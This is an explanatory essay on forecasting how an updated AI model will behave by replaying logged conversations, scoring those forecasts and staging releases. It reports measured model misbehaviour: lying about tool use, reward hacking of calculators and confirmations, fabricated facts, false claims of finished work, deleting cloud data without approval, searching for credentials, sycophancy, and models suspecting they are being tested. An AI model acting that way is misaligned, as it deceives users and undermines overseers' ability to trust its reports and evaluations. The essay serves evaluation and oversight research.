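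Rules that learn as they go can depend even more strongly on their history. Li and colleagues give an artificial example in which a coin flip determines the choice a rule makes for every visitor after the first. That choice is always right or always wrong, so each run has a success rate of 0 or 100 percent, although the average across runs is 50 percent. A longer log doesn't bring a single run closer to that average, so estimating it takes repeated runs from the start. The same applies to a conversation that can go well or badly depending on the first reply, so a developer should run each simulated conversation several times.

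### How realistic simulated users are

The simulated customers in the Nubank study wrote far more than real ones, and they also differed in ways that are harder to measure. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the users' side of WildChat conversations to write like a user instead of an assistant. They then had GPT-4o try to solve coding and math problems in conversation. It succeeded in 74.6 percent of cases when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but in only 57.4 percent when the specially trained model did. They also found that models that were better assistants tended to be less good at simulating users.

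A simulated user who is clearer and more cooperative than real people makes both models look good, which may hide the advantage of a candidate that handles vague requests well. If the developer tells the simulator to be difficult, it can introduce the opposite bias.

The developer can adapt self-replay to check the simulator. Simulated users talk to the incumbent about the same problems as in the log, and the developer compares the results with what really happened. Suppose the incumbent solved 70 percent of problems with real users but solves 85 percent with simulated users, and the candidate solves 88 percent with simulated users. The simulation has added 15 points to the incumbent's score, five times the 3-point difference between the two models. The candidate may still be better, but that conclusion assumes that the simulation raises both models' scores by about the same amount.

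Averages can match for the wrong reasons, so the developer can also compare individual messages. The simulator is given the beginning of a real conversation and writes the user's next message, and the developer compares a few thousand of these with the real ones. Useful measures include message length and how often people change the subject, complain or leave without replying. The test should use only conversations that weren't used to build the simulator. Passing it shows that the simulator behaves realistically after the incumbent's replies, but a candidate that does something new, such as offering a discount, may provoke reactions for which there are no real messages to compare. For an agent, errors in the simulated user also add to those in the simulated tools.

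### What OpenAI's one-turn result covers

Williams and colleagues, however, found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, though they give no figures for these preliminary experiments. In its shorter account, OpenAI says that simulating several turns may be important for making the method more realistic in future.

The result has two possible explanations. The earlier replies may hardly matter for the faults that the researchers counted. Or they may matter, but the simulated users were so unrealistic that they added as much error as they removed. Without a separate test of the simulated users, nobody can tell which is right.

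Other evidence supports the first explanation, at least for single replies. When the researchers compared GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own conversations, they changed both the users' messages and the model that had written the earlier answers. The largest remaining error they report, a factor of about 2.5, therefore includes the effect of having another model's answers in the history. For most of the 20 faults, this effect must have been smaller, unless the two changes happened to cancel out. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so their histories were probably similar. A candidate that answers very differently would fit less well into the old conversations.

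The one-turn forecasts did well on some faults that a grader can see in one reply. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Unsafe replies to delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

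The replay predicted that lying about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would become much rarer. It also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, which means encouraging harmful dependence on the assistant, but the live rate more than doubled. One would expect this gap if GPT-5.4 gradually drew users into such conversations, since a replay that starts from GPT-5.2's history would miss the earlier steps.

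The paper doesn't attribute the error to this, and there are other possible causes. The forecast was too low by a factor of three, which is more than 2.5, so the simulated environment was probably at least partly responsible. Different users may also have brought different problems. The forecast for calculator hacking, which doesn't need a long conversation, was much further off. A self-replay could help narrow down the cause. If GPT-5.4 encourages reliance far more often when it continues its own conversations than when it continues GPT-5.2's, the cause lies in the users or the history. To separate those two, the developer could look only at first replies, which have no conversation history.

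Grading just the last reply can't detect a fault that exists only across several replies. Examples include the repeated offers that Sheahan found, contradicting an earlier answer, taking six messages to handle a refund that needed two, and wearing customers down until they give up. A grader that reads only the candidate's new reply in context could catch a contradiction with the incumbent's earlier replies, but not with the replies the candidate would have given in their place.

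OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI says this can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges, and that earlier tests had become too easy. The grader checks every reply by the model, whereas OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final one. The company also tests resistance to misuse with simulated attackers that change their approach and escalate during the conversation.

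These simulated users are adversarial by design, so the results don't estimate how often real users will encounter a fault. They can still show that a candidate handles a worsening conversation less well than the incumbent. OpenAI reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with its policies, which makes this harder to see. If each of 100 conversations had 19 safe replies and one unsafe reply, the score would be 95 percent, even though every simulated user had received an unsafe reply. A developer who cares about what happens to a person over a whole conversation should also report the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

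## Checking replay forecasts against results after release

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a blog post about using recent conversations to predict how a new model would misbehave. It included an early version of the list of deceptive and unwanted behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked in their June 2026 study. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI claimed only that this research had let it predict, despite the difficulties, whether the true rate of a fault would rise very sharply.

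In the June study, the researchers forecast a rate for each fault, then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured in live traffic. Any developer who keeps a log can run this kind of check, and needs it to know how far to trust the next replay.

### Fixing the forecast in advance

Suppose the shop predicts from its replay that 70 of every 10,000 replies will contain a false promise, and after release the grader finds 140 per 10,000. Someone may object that half of those weren't really promises, that the first week was unusual, or that a factor of two is close enough. Any of these objections may be right, but nobody would have raised them if the grader had found 70.

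The team can protect itself by writing down, before release, the faults it will count, the grader's exact instructions, the forecast rate for each fault, the dates on which it will measure live traffic, and the rule for scoring the forecasts. It should also name a simple baseline forecast that the replay forecast should outperform. Williams and colleagues filed such a plan for GPT-5.4 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and set the measurement window at 7 to 21 days after release.

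After release, the team samples live replies the way it sampled the recorded inputs, with the same exclusions, and runs the same grader on them. If the grader is a language model that its provider may update, the team should keep the instructions fixed and also either fix the model version or have the grader relabel a few thousand saved replies that it has already labelled. If those labels change, the live rates may change too, even though the product hasn't.

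Williams and colleagues then check whether live traffic contained an important fault that wasn't on the list, whether the rate of each listed fault rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the live ones. They consider accurate rates the most ambitious goal, because a developer who forecasts the rates correctly will also get the direction of each change right.

### Scoring the forecasts

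Scoring forecasts by the direction of change is the easiest method to understand, but it ignores the size of the change. A forecast that a fault will become 5 percent more common counts as correct even if the fault becomes ten times as common. When a rate hardly changes, whether the forecast gets the direction right is mostly luck.

The error factor measures size, and is 2 whether a forecast is half the live rate or double it. The calculation breaks down if the replay finds no cases, because it then involves dividing by zero. Williams and colleagues therefore use a method called Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a case to each count:

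rate = (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1),

where *K* is the number of cases in *N* replies. Zero cases in 200,000 replies then become a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

Chance accounts for part of any error factor. The forecast for unsafe replies about self-harm under GPT-5.4 was 5.5 per 100,000, or about 11 cases in 200,000 replies. The live rate was 3.7 per 100,000, or about 26 cases in 700,000. With counts this small, even a perfect method would be wrong by a factor of 1.27 or more half the time, and by a factor of more than 2 about one time in 20. The actual error, a factor of 1.5, could easily be due to chance.

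For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the live count would be if the forecast were right. If *p* is the forecast rate, and the grader finds *K* cases in *N* live replies, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. The best possible forecast is the live rate itself. For a rare fault with a live rate of *θ*, a forecast *p* scores worse than that by about

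*p* − *θ* + *θ* ln(*θ*/*p*).

If the forecast is 10 per 100,000 and the live rate is 20, this penalty is 10 − 20 + 20 ln 2, or 3.9 per 100,000. If the forecast is 100 and the live rate is 200, the penalty is 38.6. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two, but the penalty is ten times as large for the more common fault. The average penalty over many faults therefore depends mainly on the common ones.

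This score suits a statistical test because it follows from how the data arise, as each reply either contains the fault or doesn't. It also gives forecasters no reason to state a rate they don't believe, since the true rate has the best expected score. Williams and colleagues say that in practice they care more about large error factors, but the error factor is poorly suited to statistical testing.

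### How OpenAI's forecasts did

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 was the first and only supplied inputs for forecasting its successor, so there are three sets of forecasts. Each set covers 20 faults, giving 60 comparisons between a forecast and a live rate. Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes and the other two sets in retrospect.

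OpenAI reports that forecast rates differed from live rates by a median factor of 1.5. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

To find out whether replay is better than existing methods, Williams and colleagues compared it with tests made of difficult prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its release decisions. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic, but the rates might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. OpenAI has such tests for nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three updates give 27 chances to predict whether the new model will be better or worse.

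| Disallowed content | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Live rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Live rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 only, all changes | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Replay did better only on the large changes. For example, the live rate of hateful replies rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, and the replayed rate rose from 12.2 to 20.2. Replay got the direction of only one large change wrong. Under GPT-5.2, the replayed rate of sexual content fell by a third, while the live rate rose by two thirds.

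On smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. On GPT-5.4, the only release whose outcomes the researchers hadn't seen, the two methods predicted the direction of change equally well.

Three of the difficult-prompt tests' six errors on large changes concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test always predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. That is fair, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. But these three errors reflect a weakness in only one set of prompts. Without extremism, replay would be right on 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts on 7 of 10.

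When they included the faults with no difficult-prompt test, Williams and colleagues found that replay predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes.

Results on difficult prompts don't directly predict a live failure rate, so the researchers converted them. For each fault, they used the three earlier models to fit a straight line between the logarithm of the failure rate on the difficult prompts and the logarithm of the live rate. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. Replay had a better likelihood score than these predictions for six of the nine faults, and a better average score (*p* = 0.047).

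A line through three points is a fragile baseline, though. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line implied a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the true rate was 11.4. Non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism together account for about 97 percent of replay's net advantage. Replay beat this particular way of converting test scores into rates, but a developer with a longer record of releases could probably build a better one.

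### The forecast that nothing would change

The other, simpler baseline predicted that every fault would be as common under GPT-5.4 as it had been under GPT-5.2. This requires no replay, only a measurement of GPT-5.2's live traffic. Replay did not beat this baseline. It had the better likelihood score for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse.

Williams and colleagues tested the difference between the two methods by flipping the signs of the per-fault score differences. If the methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have favoured the other method. They went through every possible combination of signs, about a million for 20 faults, and counted how many gave an average at least as favourable to replay as the real one. About 66 percent did (*p* = 0.66), so the result does not support the claim that replay is better.

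The faults that affected the average most were these, with all figures per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | No-change forecast | Replay forecast | Live rate, GPT-5.4 | Penalty for replay minus penalty for no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
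| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Sum over all 20 faults | | | | +64.6 |

Replay correctly forecast the change in lying about tools, but it predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, and the rate rose. The largest error factor was for calculator hacking, where replay forecast a sixfold fall and the rate tripled. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make replay harder to use. When replay predicts a jump in a fault, the developer can't be sure the jump is real.

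Fabricated facts should stay in the sum, because registration is supposed to prevent people from dropping a fault because its forecast failed. Without this fault, the sum would be −35.0 and would favour replay. The measurement of this fault may be unreliable. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying data caused false alarms for it, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision.

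Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall result. The first is that many of the faults were about as common under GPT-5.4 as under GPT-5.2, which makes a no-change forecast hard to beat. The second is that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true change is small. They point out that replay was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine.

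The comparison on the 11 faults is biased against the no-change forecast. These faults were selected because their rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the no-change forecast was wrong by at least 1.5 on every one of them. Replay's errors played no part in the selection. Someone who knew nothing about the models and tossed a coin to predict either a doubling or a halving would guess the direction right, and so beat the no-change forecast, on about half of the selected faults. On faults that didn't change, they would always lose. Replay did better than half, winning on eight of the 11, but the coin-tosser would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time if the faults are independent.

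Large changes matter most to someone deciding on a release, but that person has to choose which forecasts to act on before the live rates exist, and can only go by the size of the predicted change. For eight of the 20 faults, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's live rate. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast on four of them (lying about tools, confirmation hacking, voiced awareness of being evaluated, and violent crime) and less accurate on the other four (fabricated facts, calculator hacking, harassment, and false claims of real-world experience).

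According to the published rates for GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast nearly matched the study's headline figures for replay. Its median error factor was about 1.5, the same as replay's, and its correlation with the live rates on a logarithmic scale was about 0.87, against 0.88 for replay. Both correlations are high mainly because some faults are always common and others always rare. Last year's rates are enough to show that concealed uncertainty is far more common than unsafe replies about self-harm.

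Still, a no-change forecast can never warn a developer about an update, because it always predicts that the candidate will behave like the incumbent. An average score doesn't reveal this flaw. When GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, there was no earlier rate to carry forward. A replay that correctly predicts that one fault will become three times as common may be worth having even if its forecasts for the stable faults are slightly worse.

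A developer can also combine the two methods, by taking the incumbent's live rate and multiplying it by the change that the replay shows:

forecast = incumbent's live rate × (candidate's replayed rate ÷ incumbent's replayed rate).

If the simulation makes a fault look half as common as it is for both models, the bias cancels in the combined forecast. For example, the replay put harassment under GPT-5.4 at 36.5 per 100,000, but the live rate was 63.4. It also underestimated harassment under GPT-5.2, at 37.6 compared with a live rate of 56.0. The combined forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to the live rate. For the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, the median error factor is 1.49 with replay alone, 1.38 with the no-change forecast, and 1.25 with the combined forecast. This calculation covers only nine faults and uses outcomes that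 are already known, so it doesn't show that the combined forecast works, but it is a reason to register one for a future release.

### What the registration supports

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, and say that this was before GPT-5.4's release. (The dates don't quite fit. Their live sample begins on March 12, and if the window opened seven days after release, the release was on March 5. A difference in time zones might explain this, and it hardly matters, since nobody could have measured two weeks of live traffic by then.)

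After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, reran it and filed new forecasts on April 20. They kept the list of faults, the measurement window, the hypotheses, the scoring rule and the tests the same. None of them looked at the outcomes until April 21.

Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. An error in the code that converted difficult-prompt results into rates made the forecast from those prompts look worse than it was. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's live rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They corrected both mistakes and published the results from every stage.

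| | Forecasts of March 6 | Forecasts of April 20 | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay better than no change: faults | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Replay better than no change: *p* | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Replay better than difficult prompts: faults | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Replay better than difficult prompts: *p* | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The second and third results against the no-change forecast differ only because of the copying error. Correcting the number changed replay's average score from better than the no-change forecast's to worse. The conclusion would have been weak either way, because a single entry could reverse it.

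Replay's win over the difficult prompts is also less secure than its *p*-value suggests. Nine faults allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour replay at least as much as the observed combination does, so the *p*-value is 0.047. Two more would have put it above the usual limit of 5 percent. The test also treats the faults as independent, although a flaw in the simulation could affect several at once. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they corrected the rival forecast after seeing the outcomes.

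That leaves little confirmatory evidence in favour of replay. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the release, passed neither test. The April 20 forecasts were made without seeing the outcomes, so their error factors are a fair measure of the improved simulation's accuracy on one release. But by then GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than six weeks, and the team may have heard about its behaviour from other sources. The failure to beat the no-change forecast is the most robust finding, since it appears at all three stages. The registered prediction that live traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies held, assuming the audit would have detected one.

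All the comparisons limited to large changes are descriptive, as are the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In its shorter account of the study, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision after release. Someone who reads only that account could easily mistake the published forecasts for the ones filed in March.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts from replay, but checks of those forecasts against results after release have lagged behind. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. It described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

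Two months later, in the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's live rates because it had changed the simulation so much since then. The new figures suggest that the change had a large effect. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported no significant difference in harassment between that model and GPT-5.5, so its new estimate for GPT-5.5 was probably also far below 56.

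OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority for future cards. Until it publishes them, improvements to the simulation are a reason to expect better forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts are better. A developer who improves a replay between releases can avoid the problem by keeping the old version until the old forecast has been checked. The developer can also rerun the old forecast with the new version, using only inputs from before the release. The result is not strictly a forecast, but the two sides of the comparison match.

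Most of the GPT-5.6 forecasts concern differences between the replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and that unsafe replies about mental health would fall by about 40 percent. Among the deceptive behaviours, it predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10 percent and false claims to have finished work by about 30 percent, and it found no calculator hacking.

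These were the changes that passed a significance test at the 10 percent level, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many faults at once. If it tested about 20 faults, as in the June study, it should expect up to two false alarms, so one or two of the four predicted changes may be noise. The self-replay of GPT-5.5 gives some reassurance about the disallowed content, because the median error factor there was only 1.2 and most of the errors were consistent with chance.

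The GPT-5.6 card comes closer to checking a forecast for coding agents. A replay of work by OpenAI staff predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored the staff's real use of the new model, but the card doesn't give the rates from real use. The forecast was also easier than one for an unreleased product, because some of the inputs came from staff already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

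The replay of GPT-6 Astra was larger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement published with the model, cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's at severity 3 or higher. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and a rough 95 percent interval for the reduction is 30 to 69 percent. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

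The result compares the two models under simulated conditions, and OpenAI published it on the day of the release, before customers could have tested it. It would also be hard to check later. If OpenAI's staff give Astra longer or riskier tasks than they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, serious flags could become more common in live work even if the replay correctly showed that Astra is more careful with the same tasks. A fair check would need to assign similar tasks to the two models at random, or at least compare tasks of the same kind. Such a check is more important because Astra often suspected that it was being tested, and a live comparison would show whether it behaves as well outside the simulation.

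Outsiders can't check these forecasts for OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll made their forecasts from public conversations, but they still needed OpenAI's private live rates to measure the forecasts' accuracy.

### Building a record over many updates

One release can show that a forecast was badly wrong, but not how often forecasts are right. The 20 faults of GPT-5.4 all come from one model, one simulation and one period of use, so they are much less informative than 20 separate releases would be. Companies that update a product every few weeks can measure forecast accuracy better than OpenAI can, because they can collect dozens of forecasts and outcomes within a couple of years.

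Teams that run A/B tests can also check whether an offline score predicts what users do. For every past update, the team records how much the new model differed from the old one in the replay and in the A/B test. In the missing-parcel example, the first difference might be the change in the share of replies that a grader calls helpful, and the second the change in the share of customers who didn't have to ask for a human. A line fitted to these pairs can then predict the A/B difference from the replay difference. For example, each point gained in the grader's score might correspond to 0.4 points in the A/B test. The team should then test the line on updates that were left out of the fit. The conversion that Williams and colleagues used for difficult prompts worked the same way, but with only three earlier models for each fault.

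The team has to check its forecasts against live results separately for each measure. Yahoo's replay estimates came close to the live click rates, but both were based on real clicks. At Nubank, the model that did better offline reduced requests for a human without improving satisfaction. A team that had checked its offline score only against requests for a human would have overestimated what the score could predict.

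These records are hard to interpret because a team normally runs A/B tests only on candidates that have already done well offline. Suppose the correlation between offline scores and true effects is 0.7 across all candidates, and the team tests only the top fifth. Among those, the correlation drops to about 0.4 because their offline scores are all similar. Random noise in the A/B tests lowers the measured correlation further. The team might conclude that its offline test is nearly useless, even though the test has been removing the bad candidates. The team could also overrate the offline test, because if it rejects many good candidates, they are never tried on users and the record won't include their results.

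For harmless changes, such as a different order of search results, the team can solve this by occasionally running an A/B test on a random selection of rejected candidates. It can't run such a test on an assistant that invents refunds, so in that case it has to rely on whatever variation remains among the candidates it released, and on self-replays of models already in service.

A forecast can also lead a team to prevent the outcome that would have tested it. OpenAI says it has already used findings from replay to decide on fixes before release. If a replay predicts a sharp rise in false promises and the team rewrites the prompt, the live rate applies only to the new prompt. The team shouldn't count the original forecast as a false alarm, because that forecast led to the fix. It should replay the repaired version, then register and score the new forecast. It should also keep a separate list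 of the problems that earlier replays led it to fix. The list can't prove that those problems would have reached customers, but the team can run the unrepaired version on some of the recorded inputs with the real software and read the replies.

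## Deciding whether to deploy the update

Once a team has the replay results and some idea of how far to trust them, it can reject the candidate, repair it, serve it to a few users or deploy it to everyone.

The team should first check that the update changed what it was supposed to change. Schultzberg and Ottens measure how many queries get different results and how much those results differ, both overall and separately for queries where the incumbent succeeded and where it failed. Suppose the shop has rewritten its assistant's instructions to settle refund disputes better. If the replay shows almost no change in the assistant's replies to those disputes, the update can't have helped much. If replies changed only in conversations that the incumbent already handled well, the success rate can only fall or stay the same. Either result is enough reason to send the candidate back for more work.

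In *PEAR*, a candidate that passes this check moves to the next stage of testing only if the whole confidence interval for its effect is above zero. The team drops the candidate if the whole interval is below zero, and keeps it at the same stage for more testing if the interval includes zero. This rule suits a search engine whose owner loses little by keeping the current settings. A support team whose supplier is about to withdraw the old model can't wait for proof of an improvement, so it would use a non-inferiority margin instead.

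The team also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how well the current system performs. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, gives an invented example of an insurer whose system reads amounts from claim documents. The insurer requires a correctness score of 0.90, and the current system scores 0.72. A repaired version scores 0.88 on 50 test cases, which is a significant improvement, so it goes on to a canary release with a tenth of the traffic, even though it doesn't meet the insurer's standard. Releasing it may be sensible, since the current system is worse, but someone should make that decision knowing that the new version falls short.

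Repairing the candidate makes sense when its new failures have a common cause, such as an instruction it follows too literally. The team then has to replay all the recorded inputs through the repaired version, because a prompt change that stops the assistant from falsely promising refunds may also stop it from confirming real ones.

### When replay could be enough

A replay alone could justify full deployment if the change is small, the inputs are stable, the log contains the right answers, and any harm from mistakes is minor and easy for staff to undo. Few updates meet all these conditions.

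Replay results might be enough to justify deploying a retrained document classifier. An insurer might use one to sort incoming letters into claims, complaints and cancellations, with clerks redirecting any letter that reaches the wrong desk. Suppose the current model misfiled 2.4 percent of 20,000 letters from last month, and the candidate misfiles 2.1 percent of them in replay. The letters don't depend on how the classifier sorted earlier ones, and a mistake delays a letter by a few hours. The insurer could switch to the candidate on this evidence, keep the old model ready and have someone check a sample each week.

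Even here, the insurer should check whether clerks sometimes deal with a misfiled letter without correcting its label. If they do, the log will list the incumbent's mistake as the right answer, and the test will count the candidate's better answer as an error. The insurer should also check whether any letters have legal deadlines. Misfiling one of those may cause irreversible harm, so they need a separate, stricter limit.

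An update to a chat model usually fails at least two of the conditions, because many of the model's replies have no single right answer and its effects on people can build up over weeks. A replay can still show that the candidate invents refunds, which is reason enough to block it. But a good result justifies only trying the candidate on a few customers.

Replay is least adequate when a coding agent gains new permissions. Suppose an agent that could only propose changes to a company's servers is now allowed to make them itself. The log contains no changes the agent made itself, so a replay can test how well the new model proposes changes, but not how it will use its new permissions. Tests on simulated servers provide some evidence, but GPT-6 Astra often suspected that it was being tested, which is a reason for caution.

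The company can separate the new model from the new permissions by first releasing the model with the old permissions. It can then let the agent propose changes for an engineer to approve or reject. If the engineers find no dangerous proposal among 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 changes a day would make a dangerous one about every five days. The company therefore needs backups and firm limits on what the agent can access, however well it does in tests.

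### A release sequence with limits set in advance

For most updates, the team has to combine replay with live stages. The shop could write down a plan like this before it starts:

| Stage | What it adds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 10,000 recorded inputs | Both models on the same inputs | Failure rate at most 0.5 points worse, at the upper end of the interval |
| Shadow run for three days | Current questions, real look-ups, real load | 95 percent of replies within four seconds |
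| Canary release to 5 percent of customers | Reactions to the candidate, real refunds | Withdraw at 18 false promises in the first 1,000 conversations |
| A/B test on half of the customers for four weeks | A fair comparison of outcomes over time | Requests for a human at most 1 point higher, at the upper end of the interval |
| Full release | All customers and uses | Old model ready for a month |

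During the shadow run, the shop has to block every action by the candidate that would change something. Otherwise, the candidate will pay real refunds, even though customers never see its replies.

The canary limit shows how a developer can weigh the harm of exposing users to the candidate. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and the candidate handles 500 of them. The incumbent makes a false promise in 1 percent of conversations. If the candidate does so in 3 percent, it has about a 99 percent chance of reaching the limit of 18 false promises within two days. Over those two days, about 20 more customers than usual would receive a false promise, compared with about 400 more under a full release. If the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, the limit will stop it by mistake only about one time in 70.

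The shop can withdraw the candidate as soon as it reaches a limit, but it shouldn't expand the release early because of one good day, since almost any candidate will have one if the test runs long enough. The A/B test also needs a minimum length. If a fifth of customers normally ask for a human, the shop would need about 25,000 conversations per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point rise. It would have those after five days, but it would still know little about customers who come back two weeks later with their problem unsolved.

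*PEAR* describes a real sequence of this kind. The first three stages take hours and the last takes days, and a person must approve each candidate before any shopper sees it. The published experiments began with shadow traffic because restrictions on moving data between regions kept the team from using replay. Across three tasks, the team ran 454 experimental groups on shadow traffic, many of them repeats of the same setting, and promoted 13 candidates. If the team used 95 percent intervals and promoted a candidate on any single good result, it would have promoted about 11 even if every setting had been useless.

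The live stages were therefore essential. In one task, the candidates from the first two rounds of searching produced no significant gain in the final test, while one from the third raised orders per daily user by 3.3 percent. Estimated gains also shrank between stages. One candidate's estimated gain in orders fell from 46 percent on shadow traffic to 15 percent in the short live test and 2.7 percent in the long one. Another's fell from 62 to 30 to 2.2 percent. The team compares only the direction of these effects, because the measures and conditions differed between stages. But picking the best of many noisy results would also make the gains shrink in later tests.

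*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of checks for customer service at the food-delivery company Meituan, which wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. The offline stage uses simulated customers instead of replay. Each version handles the same 559 cases, and its score is the average of the percentage of cases it passes and the percentage of conversations without a confirmed fault. A new version has to score at least as well as the one in service, then go through a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and get a person's approval.

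| Version | Cases passed | Faulty conversations | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The offline score rose every time, but V1 did worse with customers than V0. That drop could be chance, since the *p*-value of 0.03 for V0's gap implies a standard error of about two points, and V1's is probably similar. Even so, the offline scores understated how far V1 was behind GPT-5.4, which it trailed by 1.7 points offline and 8 points with customers. V4 and V5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with customers, but neither lead was statistically significant.

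The live comparisons also gave some of Meituan's customers a less satisfying assistant than the old one for about five weeks. During V1's period, about eight more in every 100 customers who left a rating gave fewer than four stars out of five. The model learned from its mistakes in service, which benefited Meituan but not the customers who received the worse answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

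In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that had passed offline tests and an A/B test. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

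The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

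OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. It relied on the metrics and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

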